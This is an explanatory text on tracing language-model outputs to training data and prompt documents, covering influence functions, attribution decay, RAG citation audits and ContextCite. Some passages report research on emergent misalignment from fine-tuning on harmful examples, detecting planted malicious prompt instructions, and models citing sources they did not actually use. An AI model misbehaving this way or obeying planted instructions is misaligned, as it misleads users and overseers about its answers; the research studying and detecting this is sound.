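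One extra training step gives only indirect evidence of what the original training did. The ranking of the methods also isn't settled. Berdoz and colleagues ran a similar test with an incomplete version of TrackStar, and BM25 did much better.

The size of the collection also affects how well a method scores. For each fact, Chang and colleagues divided 1 by the rank of the first sentence that stated it, then averaged the results to score each method. TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched for that sentence among 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. A method that works on a small selection of texts may therefore fail on a realistic training set.

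### Training without the facts

A stricter test is to remove the sentences that bear on a fact and retrain the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2-style models, using Wikipedia and Common Corpus, a set of public-domain and openly licensed texts. They tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They worded each fact three ways and counted it as learned only if the model chose the right answer from a list of candidates all three times.

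They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the collection. For the second round of training, they removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named just one, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because removing every mention of France, for example, would have changed the collection too much.

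| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Facts with enough mentions | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned from the full data | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Learned from the filtered data | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Learned only from the full data | 52 facts | 261 facts |
| Highest share of top-ten sentences naming both entities | 35% | 26% |

The filtered models lost 52 and 261 facts, about 46% and 40% of those the full models had learned. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, so the filtered models must also have gained roughly 30 and 160 facts that the full models got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice test. For example, a model that has seen fewer mentions of Warsaw in training is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses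 may also be due to chance.

More than half of the learned facts survived the filtering. The filters could have missed some sentences, such as those using an unusual name for an entity. A model can also guess from related facts. For example, it may learn from texts about other people that someone with a Polish name was probably born in Poland.

To test the influence methods, the researchers used only facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. For each fact, each method ranked the removed sentences together with five million sampled sentences, comparing each sentence's influence on the correct statement with its influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". Even with the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for Common Corpus, and 26% for Wikipedia. The search would probably have been harder in the full collections, where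 the removed sentences would have been ranked against more sentences.

On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences chosen by K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, named only one of the two entities, and only 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that a correction for the size of the gradients gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. Other sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong entities, such as the capital of a different country.

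The share of useful sentences may be higher than the precision figures suggest, because some of the three quarters counted as misses may have helped the model. A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may help a model learn that Warsaw is a city, which makes Warsaw a more likely answer to a question about capitals. For less common entities, the researchers removed sentences with a single name before they retrained the model, but still counted those sentences as misses when a method found them. However, a reader who opened the top results to check a fact would usually find sentences that neither state nor contradict it.

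Ruis and colleagues got a similar result with much larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis's team applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and the 500 most influential documents included ones that supported the fact in only 30–55% of cases.

### Grammar was easier to remove

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same test on four grammatical patterns. One involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence from a pair 86% of the time. When they removed sentences with this pattern from the training data and trained again, accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

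The influence methods also did better on most of these patterns than on facts. For sentences such as "There are few cars", as opposed to "There are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern. The lowest figure was 30%, for words such as "himself" and "herself". BM25 scored 100% on that pattern, probably because searching for a specific word is enough to find it.

As with facts, some of the other sentences were relevant without containing the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because in both sentences a later word has to agree with "boy". A search for the exact pattern would miss the first sentence.

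### Each kind of method finds different texts

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three gradient methods with BM25. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* covers a wider range of methods in four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or shared words. The paper tests how well one method's scores predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it passed 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning.

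When the researchers looked at individual examples, BM25 often matched instructions that recurred throughout the training data. The other methods were more likely to group examples by the type of response, such as a refusal to answer, even when their subjects were unrelated.

These comparisons used fine-tuned models and had no retraining results to show which method was right. They do show that one method is a poor substitute for another from a different family. The researchers also warn that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a payment dispute, for instance, an author and an AI company could each present a ranking that favoured their side.

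### Tracing a concept instead of one sentence

One reason influence methods pick irrelevant texts may be that they start from the exact wording of a single output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a concept inside the model instead. They take a concept vector v, such as the direction of a probe or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, and replace the gradient of the output with the gradient of the concept's activation:

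influence(z) = ∇(v · h) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for a test prompt, H is the Hessian and ℓ_z is the model's error on the training text z. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in other situations. They fine-tuned models on four data sets that each mixed normal examples with bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or code with security flaws. They then removed the examples with the most influence on an "evil" direction, trained again and had a language model grade the results. Removing these examples reduced the bad behaviour more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

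For one prompt about revenge, ordinary influence functions highlighted training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept method highlighted texts about conspiracy theories and crime, which are more plausible sources of the behaviour.

The method takes as long as an ordinary influence function. A shortcut that only compares each text's activations with the concept vector took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. The shortcut sometimes failed when the bad examples were unlike the test prompts, as with mistakes in school mathematics, but it did best on a set of real conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the shortcut ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for "evil" instead of 2.3.

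*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image models, tracing a style or an object instead of the whole picture. These methods suit behaviours and styles, which many training examples share. Kowal and colleagues didn't test them on facts, where they may help less. To trace the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a researcher would need a vector for the link between Warsaw and Poland. A vector for Poland alone would probably lead back to sentences that mention only Poland.

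### Images that no single source would change

A better method cannot find an influential source if no single source had much influence. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how often this happens with diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For each picture y, they worked out what the model would have produced from the same noise if it had never seen source i. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius:

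CR = maxᵢ d(y, y₋ᵢ)

where y₋ᵢ is the picture produced without source i and d measures the difference between two pictures. If the radius is small, the picture doesn't depend much on any single source.

To avoid retraining a model for every source, researchers built models from several separately trained networks and averaged the networks' predictions. With four networks, for example, there are six ways to choose two, so six training images can each be assigned to a different pair. To remove an image's influence completely, a program switches off the two networks trained on it. Every other image still has at least one network that learned from it. With 20 networks and ten assigned to each image, there would be enough combinations for more than 180,000 images.

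Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on seven collections, using between 256 and 162,770 images. A source was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. They call this attribution decay. They found it both when they compared pixels and when they used software that compares what the pictures show, although the relationship was looser with the software.

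In one of their examples, a model trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different picture. In another example, a model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left the picture almost unchanged, so the resemblance had suggested the wrong source. Such false attributions became more common as the training sets grew.

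The unusual design of the ensembles doesn't seem to explain the result. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same decline. In another check, they divided the data into 96 groups, so that removing one always removed the same share. The radius still fell as the total amount of data grew.

They think this happens because many images teach the model the same features, so the remaining images can make up for a missing one. If so, language models may behave the same way, but the experiments covered only image models.

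### What attribution decay leaves open

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reports that even a picture that looks exactly like an artist's work would stay the same if that work were removed. This goes further than the paper by Dai and Gifford, who note that models trained on around a billion images can still produce near-copies of individual training images, at a rate of about one in a million. Such a copy may well depend on its original. In their own test for complete independence, only 14 of 3,731 black-and-white digits stayed identical whichever source they removed. Most changed slightly, and someone has to decide how large a change must be to matter.

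The results also cover only one source at a time. A model might draw a picture quite differently if it had never seen any Impressionist paintings, even if removing Monet alone changed very little. *GUDA* describes a method for estimating the effect of such a group by briefly training the model further to make it forget the group, instead of retraining it from scratch.

Planted signals are much easier to trace because they aren't redundant. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) adds invisible watermarks to training images and trains the model to reproduce them in the pictures it generates. Each watermark can stand for an artist or a style, and only the images in that group teach it to the model, so finding it in a generated picture points back to those images. This lack of redundancy also means that success with planted examples, such as the harmful texts that RepT found, is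 weak evidence that a method can trace ordinary knowledge. The watermark has to be added before training, so it cannot help an artist whose work a developer has already used without one.

### Credit when no single source was necessary

No single vote decides an election won by 1,000 votes, but the winner still needs the votes. Records C and D are redundant in the same way, so a payment scheme based on leave-one-out effects would pay their authors nothing.

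Shapley values would split the credit between the two authors, but only by giving each record an equal share. If C's author submitted nine more copies of it, they would get 10 of the 11 shares without having taught the model anything new. Anyone designing a fair scheme would have to choose whether to count records, authors or distinct ideas, because no attribution formula can settle that.

*Diffusing the Creator* (2023) argues that people should see AI outputs as the work of collectives, in which users, developers and producers of training data can have claims of different strengths. This view fits the evidence on redundancy better than a search for a single author does. But it doesn't establish how much to pay each person, and the share for any one picture might be too small to be worth calculating.

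Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay could weaken copyright claims, because a developer could argue that an output didn't depend on the copyrighted work. But a developer can train on a work without any particular output depending on it. An author trying to show that a company used their work needs evidence that it was in the training data, such as a provenance record, and comparing outputs may not provide that evidence.

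## Tracing an answer to documents in the prompt

Testing the influence of a document in the prompt is much easier than testing the influence of a training text, because a program can delete the document and rerun the model without retraining it. Many services instead have the model write its own citations. A citation can point to a real page that supports the answer even when the model didn't get the answer from that page.

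### From question to citation

Researchers call answering from retrieved documents retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested a system that answers real users' questions from Wikipedia. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the articles into chunks of 100 tokens and puts the page title at the start of each.
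2. BM25 finds the 30 chunks that best match the question.
3. A second program ranks these again and puts the top five into the prompt.
4. The model, Command R+, predicts which chunks are relevant and which it should cite.
5. The model writes an answer without citations, followed by a version with them.

Each stage can fail. For an airline's chatbot, the failures might look like this:

| Stage | Possible failure |
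|---|---|
| Collecting documents | The collection still includes an outdated policy page |
| Cutting them into chunks | A refund rule and its exception end up in different chunks |
| Searching | The search misses a page that says "compassionate travel" instead of "bereavement fares" |
| Ranking | The right chunk comes sixth, but only five go into the prompt |
| Writing the answer | The model misreads a chunk, or answers from its weights |
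| Adding citations | The model cites a page that mentions the fare but not the deadline |

Some systems add citations only after the answer is complete, by searching for pages that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. A model that writes citations as it answers may cite what it used, but nothing guarantees this.

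### Support and cause

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, define the two meanings of "source" by the test each requires. Corroborative attribution compares a source's content with the claim, checking, for example, whether the source contains the same words, paraphrases the claim or logically implies it. The result doesn't depend on the model, since a page that supports a sentence would support it no matter who wrote the sentence.

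Contributive attribution compares a model's output with what it would have produced without the source. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data, comparing the output with that of a model trained without the source. They suggest extending it to the prompt by comparing the same model's outputs with and without the source in the prompt.

Answers with and without a source can be compared by probability or by meaning. In one example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed to the claim. If the answer became "3,475,000 metres", the source affected only the wording. Existing methods for tracing answers to training data mostly measure changes in the model's error, which could be large in both cases.

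A cited document can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, produces "Berlin" from its weights, and then cites a retrieved page that contains the same fact. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had taken the fact from that page.

A passage can also cause a claim it doesn't support. Suppose an airline's policy page says, "We accept refund requests within 90 days, except for bereavement fares", and the chatbot tells a customer they have 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. The page caused the error but contradicts it. A search for supporting pages would find nothing, while a test of influence could find the sentence the model misread.

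### Precision and recall

Evaluators usually score citations for support, using two measures:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements that need one

A person or a language model judges whether the cited passage implies the statement. Worledge and colleagues call the second measure "coverage". They use "attribution recall" for the share of all supporting documents that the answer cites. Attribution recall matters for a question about a drug, for example, where a reader may need every relevant study.

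An answer can have high citation precision and still lack a citation the reader needs. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months". If all five citations are correct, precision is 100%, but the reader has no source for the fact they asked about. If "novel", "the choice" and "three months" count as three statements, recall is two thirds.

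A correct citation may also be too broad to be useful. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably identified the relevant documents but were much worse at marking the exact passage that supported a claim.

Neither measure tests whether the cited page influenced the answer. A system that answered every question from its weights and then found a good supporting page could score 100% on both.

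### Audits of AI search and news assistants

The largest recent audit of citations in news answers comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 3,000 answers (Reuters, 2025) from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major problems with accuracy in 20% (EBU, 2025). Sourcing was the most common fault, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers.

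The average combines very different rates for different products. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's answers. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%.

Answers improved somewhat during 2025. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a BBC study from February, compared with 37% in the later one. The 37% figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45%. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication that had similar results to the international study.

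Smaller tests have also found many bad links. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in March 2025 and concluded that all were bad at citing news. In September 2025, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots every day for Québec's five most important news stories, with a link to an article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and only 142 links, or 17% of the total, led to an article that fully matched the chatbot's summary. Roy used one prompt about one province, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of questions.

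Companies have since replaced many of the models behind these products, so the error rates may be out of date. Drawing on more recent audits, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A citation check would miss this failure if each statement had a supporting source.

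Few readers are likely to notice a bad citation. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Deleting sentences at random

These audits check whether a source supports an answer. To find out which parts of a prompt influenced it, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a form of context attribution that works with any language model whose probabilities are available:

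1. Split the documents in the prompt into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying.
3. Run the model on the shortened prompt and calculate the probability p that it would write its original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program multiplies together the probabilities that the model now gives to each token of the old one.
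4. Convert p to a logit, ln[p / (1 − p)].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sentences kept. Its weights are the sentences' scores.

The fit minimises

Σᵢ [ yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the logit in run i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if that run kept sentence j and 0 if it didn't. The constant b is the predicted logit when every sentence is gone. The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

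Suppose the prompt contains three sentences, and the third, about baggage, has no effect on the answer. The first two have these effects:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | −2 |
| Second only | 0.50 | 0 |
| First only | 0.88 | 2 |
| Both | 0.98 | 4 |

Adding the second sentence raises the probability by 0.38 if the first is absent and by 0.10 if it is present, but it raises the logit by 2 in both cases. A linear model can therefore fit the logits exactly, with weights of 4, 2 and 0. The penalty would make the first two weights slightly smaller. For a long answer, p is tiny and the logit nearly equals the log-probability, ln p.

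For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. Ordinary regression would need at least one run per sentence. With the penalty, fewer runs are enough when only a few sentences matter. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

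In another example, the model names Steven Wilson as an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The two highest-scoring passages each support half of this answer. A passage about the album scored 7.96, and one about his work with King Crimson scored 5.17.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summarization with two small models. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of the original answer at least as much as deleting sentences chosen using attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time. Finding a planted instruction, like finding a planted training example, is easier than tracing a fact that several documents repeat.

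### LIME applied to documents

ContextCite is LIME with sentences as the features. The shortened prompts are LIME's altered copies, and the logit of the original answer is the output that the linear model fits. The main difference is that LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original input, while ContextCite weights every run equally, so its scores describe the model's behaviour across all possible deletions, not just small ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who also compare ContextCite to LIME, tried the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, but equal weighting gave more influential sentences, especially with few runs.

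Because the source is part of the input here, the same method can explain the answer and trace its source. ContextCite is similar to datamodels, but for each selection of passages it reruns the same model instead of training a new one. A passage may get a low score if it repeats information the model learned in training.

Like LIME, ContextCite also has difficulty with features that interact. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit is 2 if the prompt contains at least one of them and −2 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, because the other can replace it. If ContextCite counts all four combinations of the sentences equally and applies no penalty, it gives each sentence a score of 2, which divides the credit fairly. But it wrongly predicts that deleting one sentence would lower the logit by 2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking its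 predictions on a few runs left out of the fit.

Deleting sentences can cause other errors:

- If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement may get no source, because the model can work out the age from the first.
- If a document says "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John.

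### Faster methods and trained citations

With 32 runs, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and one set is enough to score every statement in the answer. Other methods are designed to use less computation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, and TracLLM, which uses a guided search to handle long prompts.

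Trinh and colleagues compared the methods by how much their top-ranked passages helped a model answer correctly. The score combines how much of the documents' benefit remains when the prompt contains only those passages with how much disappears when those passages are deleted. For Llama 3 8B and one passage, TracLLM scored 0.61, ContextCite 0.38 and AttriBoT 0.31. With three passages, ContextCite scored 0.56, TracLLM 0.53 and AttriBoT 0.43. The best method therefore depends on how many passages a user wants to see.

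SelfCite (2025) uses deletion to improve a model's own citations. It rewards the model for citing sentences that make the answer less likely when removed and are enough on their own to keep it likely. The model is therefore rewarded for citing text that influenced its answer, whereas citation training otherwise tends to reward only citing text that supports the answer.

### Do citations show what the model used?

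Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. They suspected that models often answer from memory and then look for a document with matching words to cite, a behaviour they call post-rationalisation. If so, adding a few matching words to an irrelevant document might be enough to get it cited.

They took short phrases that Command R+ had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of another document. They then asked the question again. In 63–70% of cases, the new answer repeated the phrase, and they checked whether it now cited the altered document:

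| Document that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which goes further than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may already have supported the statement. The document the model originally cited could also still be in the prompt, so the answer might have come from there and not from memory. The results are good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, particularly one on the right subject.

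van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that answered it or an irrelevant one. They then copied activations between the two runs and measured the effect on the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence.

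Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question could restore the citation or prevent it, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question if the same name appears in the document. Van Dort and Heuss had expected the activation where the model produces the answer, "Kampala", to matter more than it did, because a faithful citation should depend on how the model got its answer.

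They could also add or remove citations while leaving the answers mostly intact. Amplifying the parts of the model that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening the parts that citations depended on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that whether the model cites depends on a process that runs alongside the one that produces its answer. They didn't trace the second process, so the two may overlap more than this suggests. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. On questions that required several documents, the model originally cited exactly the right ones in only 0.1% of its answers, although the count missed some citations in an unexpected format. Larger models trained to cite may work differently.

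## Telling memory from context

Deleting a passage from the prompt reveals little if the passage states a fact that the model already has in its weights, because the answer may not change. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a manual page that correctly states that a command works in an older version of pandas, a software library. A model with this fact in its weights could answer without the page, so the page may get a score close to zero, as would a page on an unrelated subject.

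The table shows the logit of a correct answer in two imaginary cases.

| What the model has | Irrelevant passage | Passage that repeats a known fact |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage | 2 | 2 |
| Memory only | 2 | 2 |
| Passage only | −2 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

Deleting the passage compares the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the third row. Shapley values use all four rows, and would give the passage 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. But deleting a fact from a model's weights is harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt, so the last two rows are usually unknown. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when memory and retrieved text agree, the output cannot show which one the model relied on.

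Researchers have therefore set up experiments in which they control what the model knows, what the prompt contains, or both.

### Teaching a model some of the passages

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held back a second collection. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they chose three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled them and had GPT-4o join all six into one document. The models learned from the first collection. Without any document in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

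Trinh and colleagues then tested whether four context-attribution methods could identify which passages the model had already learned. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM measure how the probability of the answer changes when passages are missing, while TokenShapley compares the activations for the answer with those for the passages. None of these methods identifies a source, so the researchers assumed that the model already knew a relevant passage's content if the passage had little effect. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, they counted a passage as new if it received at least a sixth of the total score. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

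After fine-tuning, the three methods that use probabilities gave lower scores, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The passages' rankings also changed. In the table, "agreement" compares each method's ranking before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top places. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. "Usefulness" is how much the method's top three passages helped the original model answer correctly.

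| Method | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 32B | Usefulness, Llama 3 8B | Usefulness, Qwen3 8B | Usefulness, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

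Two random orderings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.33, so several of these rankings matched their pre-fine-tuning versions little better than chance. TracLLM was the best at finding useful passages for both Qwen models, but its rankings were among the least stable.

New knowledge may not be the only reason for the changes, since fine-tuning also alters a model in other ways. Fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated text would have helped to separate these effects. The correct labels record only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, but all six passages were in the prompt, where the model could have read any of them. The 52% therefore shows that these scores can't be used to tell whether a model has learned a passage before, but it doesn't show how often the model relied on its memory.

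The ambiguity matters when a developer acts on the scores. For instance, SelfCite would give a model little reward for citing a good source that repeats information the model already learned in training, because removing the source hardly changes the answer.

### Forcing an answer from one source

Brink and colleagues made sure that only one source was available for each answer. Their data set, AttriWiki, comes from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

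1. A program chooses up to three names from each passage.
2. It asks the model for each name in three different ways, without showing the passage. One correct reply is enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to answer from memory.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one, so the model has to answer from the text.
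5. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The river is called", and the program records the model's activations as it completes the sentence.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. Brink and colleagues then trained probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each source and averages the two results. Guessing would score about 0.5.

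| What the classifier uses | Macro-F1 across the three models |
|---|---|
| Wording of the passage | 0.65–0.67 |
| Last layer, first token of the answer | 0.84 |
| Blend of all layers, first token of the answer | 0.91–0.92 |
| Blend of all layers, last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 |

The wording alone contains some information about the source, because passages about well-known names tend to use more general words, such as "countries". The activations clearly contain much more.

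The recall test in step 2 could miss some knowledge. *From Storage to Access* (2026) reports a gap between the facts a model's weights encode and those it can access. A model that fails all three attempts may therefore still have a trace of the name, and the passage might only help the model retrieve it.

The linear probe also did well on two other sets of questions, with accuracies from 92% to more than 99%. However, every question in one set came with a passage that contained the answer, and the questions in the other set had no passage. A classifier that only checked for a passage would have scored 100% on both. Brink and colleagues therefore ran three further tests:

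- When they paired known facts with random passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. It doesn't just detect that a passage is present.
- When they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%. A small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki, fell to 54%.
- When both the model's memory and the passage were enough to answer the question, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage.

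Brink and colleagues conclude from the last test that models favour the passage when they could answer from either the passage or memory. But nobody knows the true source of those answers, so the test can't confirm that the probe was right. In AttriWiki, the name appears in the prompt in every example labelled as contextual and in none of those labelled as parametric. A probe that partly detects the name would therefore also attribute these answers to the passage, and the drop to 72% suggests that this probe does partly detect the name.

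They also compared the probe's labels with the source each question required. When the model knew the fact and was given an irrelevant passage, relying on the passage increased errors by up to about 70%. When the model needed the passage, relying on memory increased them by about 30%. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers were wrong otherwise, an increase of 70% would make it 34%. This is a correlation, so the wrong source may not have caused all of the extra errors.

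Many answers were wrong even when the source was correct. A model can misinterpret the right policy page or recall a fact incorrectly, so an airline that knew the source of its chatbot's reply would still have to check the reply.

### Contradicting what the model knows

A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt contradicts what the model has in its weights. In an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks a question about it. The researcher doesn't need a probe to tell which source the model used, because "London" comes from the prompt and "Paris" from memory.

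The same paper cites a 2021 study by Longpre and others in which models often relied on their memory. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, also says that models often ignore a prompt that conflicts with their memory. She adds that a model's weights can contain facts that contradict each other.

In more recent experiments, models usually followed the prompt. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had six models answer questions from retrieved passages. They then took a value from each answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. Of the answers that gave a clear result, the share that kept the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models attached a citation to 89–100% of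 the answers that kept the original value, although the altered passages no longer contained it.

An earlier version of the experiment left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to remember it. This roughly doubled the measured rates. Other studies that swap names or dates could have the same problem.

The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The test therefore partly measures how a model reacts to a suspicious passage. When the passage gives the correct date, a model that rejected the false one might take the date from the passage, while a model that followed the false one might rely on its memory.

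AttriWiki avoids this difficulty because its sources never conflict. Brink and colleagues also tested their probe on conflicts, where it scored 0.77–0.81. An earlier probe trained on conflicts scored 0.64–0.76. This suggests that cases with and without conflict share part of the signal, but the results varied by subject. On questions about companies and their products, Brink and colleagues' probe scored only 0.37 for one model. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) mixes the two designs, using contradictory passages for contextual knowledge and, for parametric knowledge, questions without a passage. A difference between the groups might therefore reflect the source, the conflict or just the presence of a passage.

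Abbas and colleagues also tested whether, without altering the passages, ten attribution methods could identify which answers came from memory. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, and software that checks whether a passage supports a claim averaged 0.514 over the six models. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

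Even this was not accurate enough to be useful. Answers from memory were rare, so at best 45% of the flagged answers came from memory. The signal also mostly reflected whether the model knew the value. For values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

### Reading a source and changing it

A probe can identify an answer's source without showing how the model chose it. Similarly, a probe could read the applicant's age in the loan model even though age had no effect on the score.

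*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studied this choice by varying how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt stated that the grass was definitely purple, while another mentioned an unverified rumour that it was. Models followed the confident version much more often.

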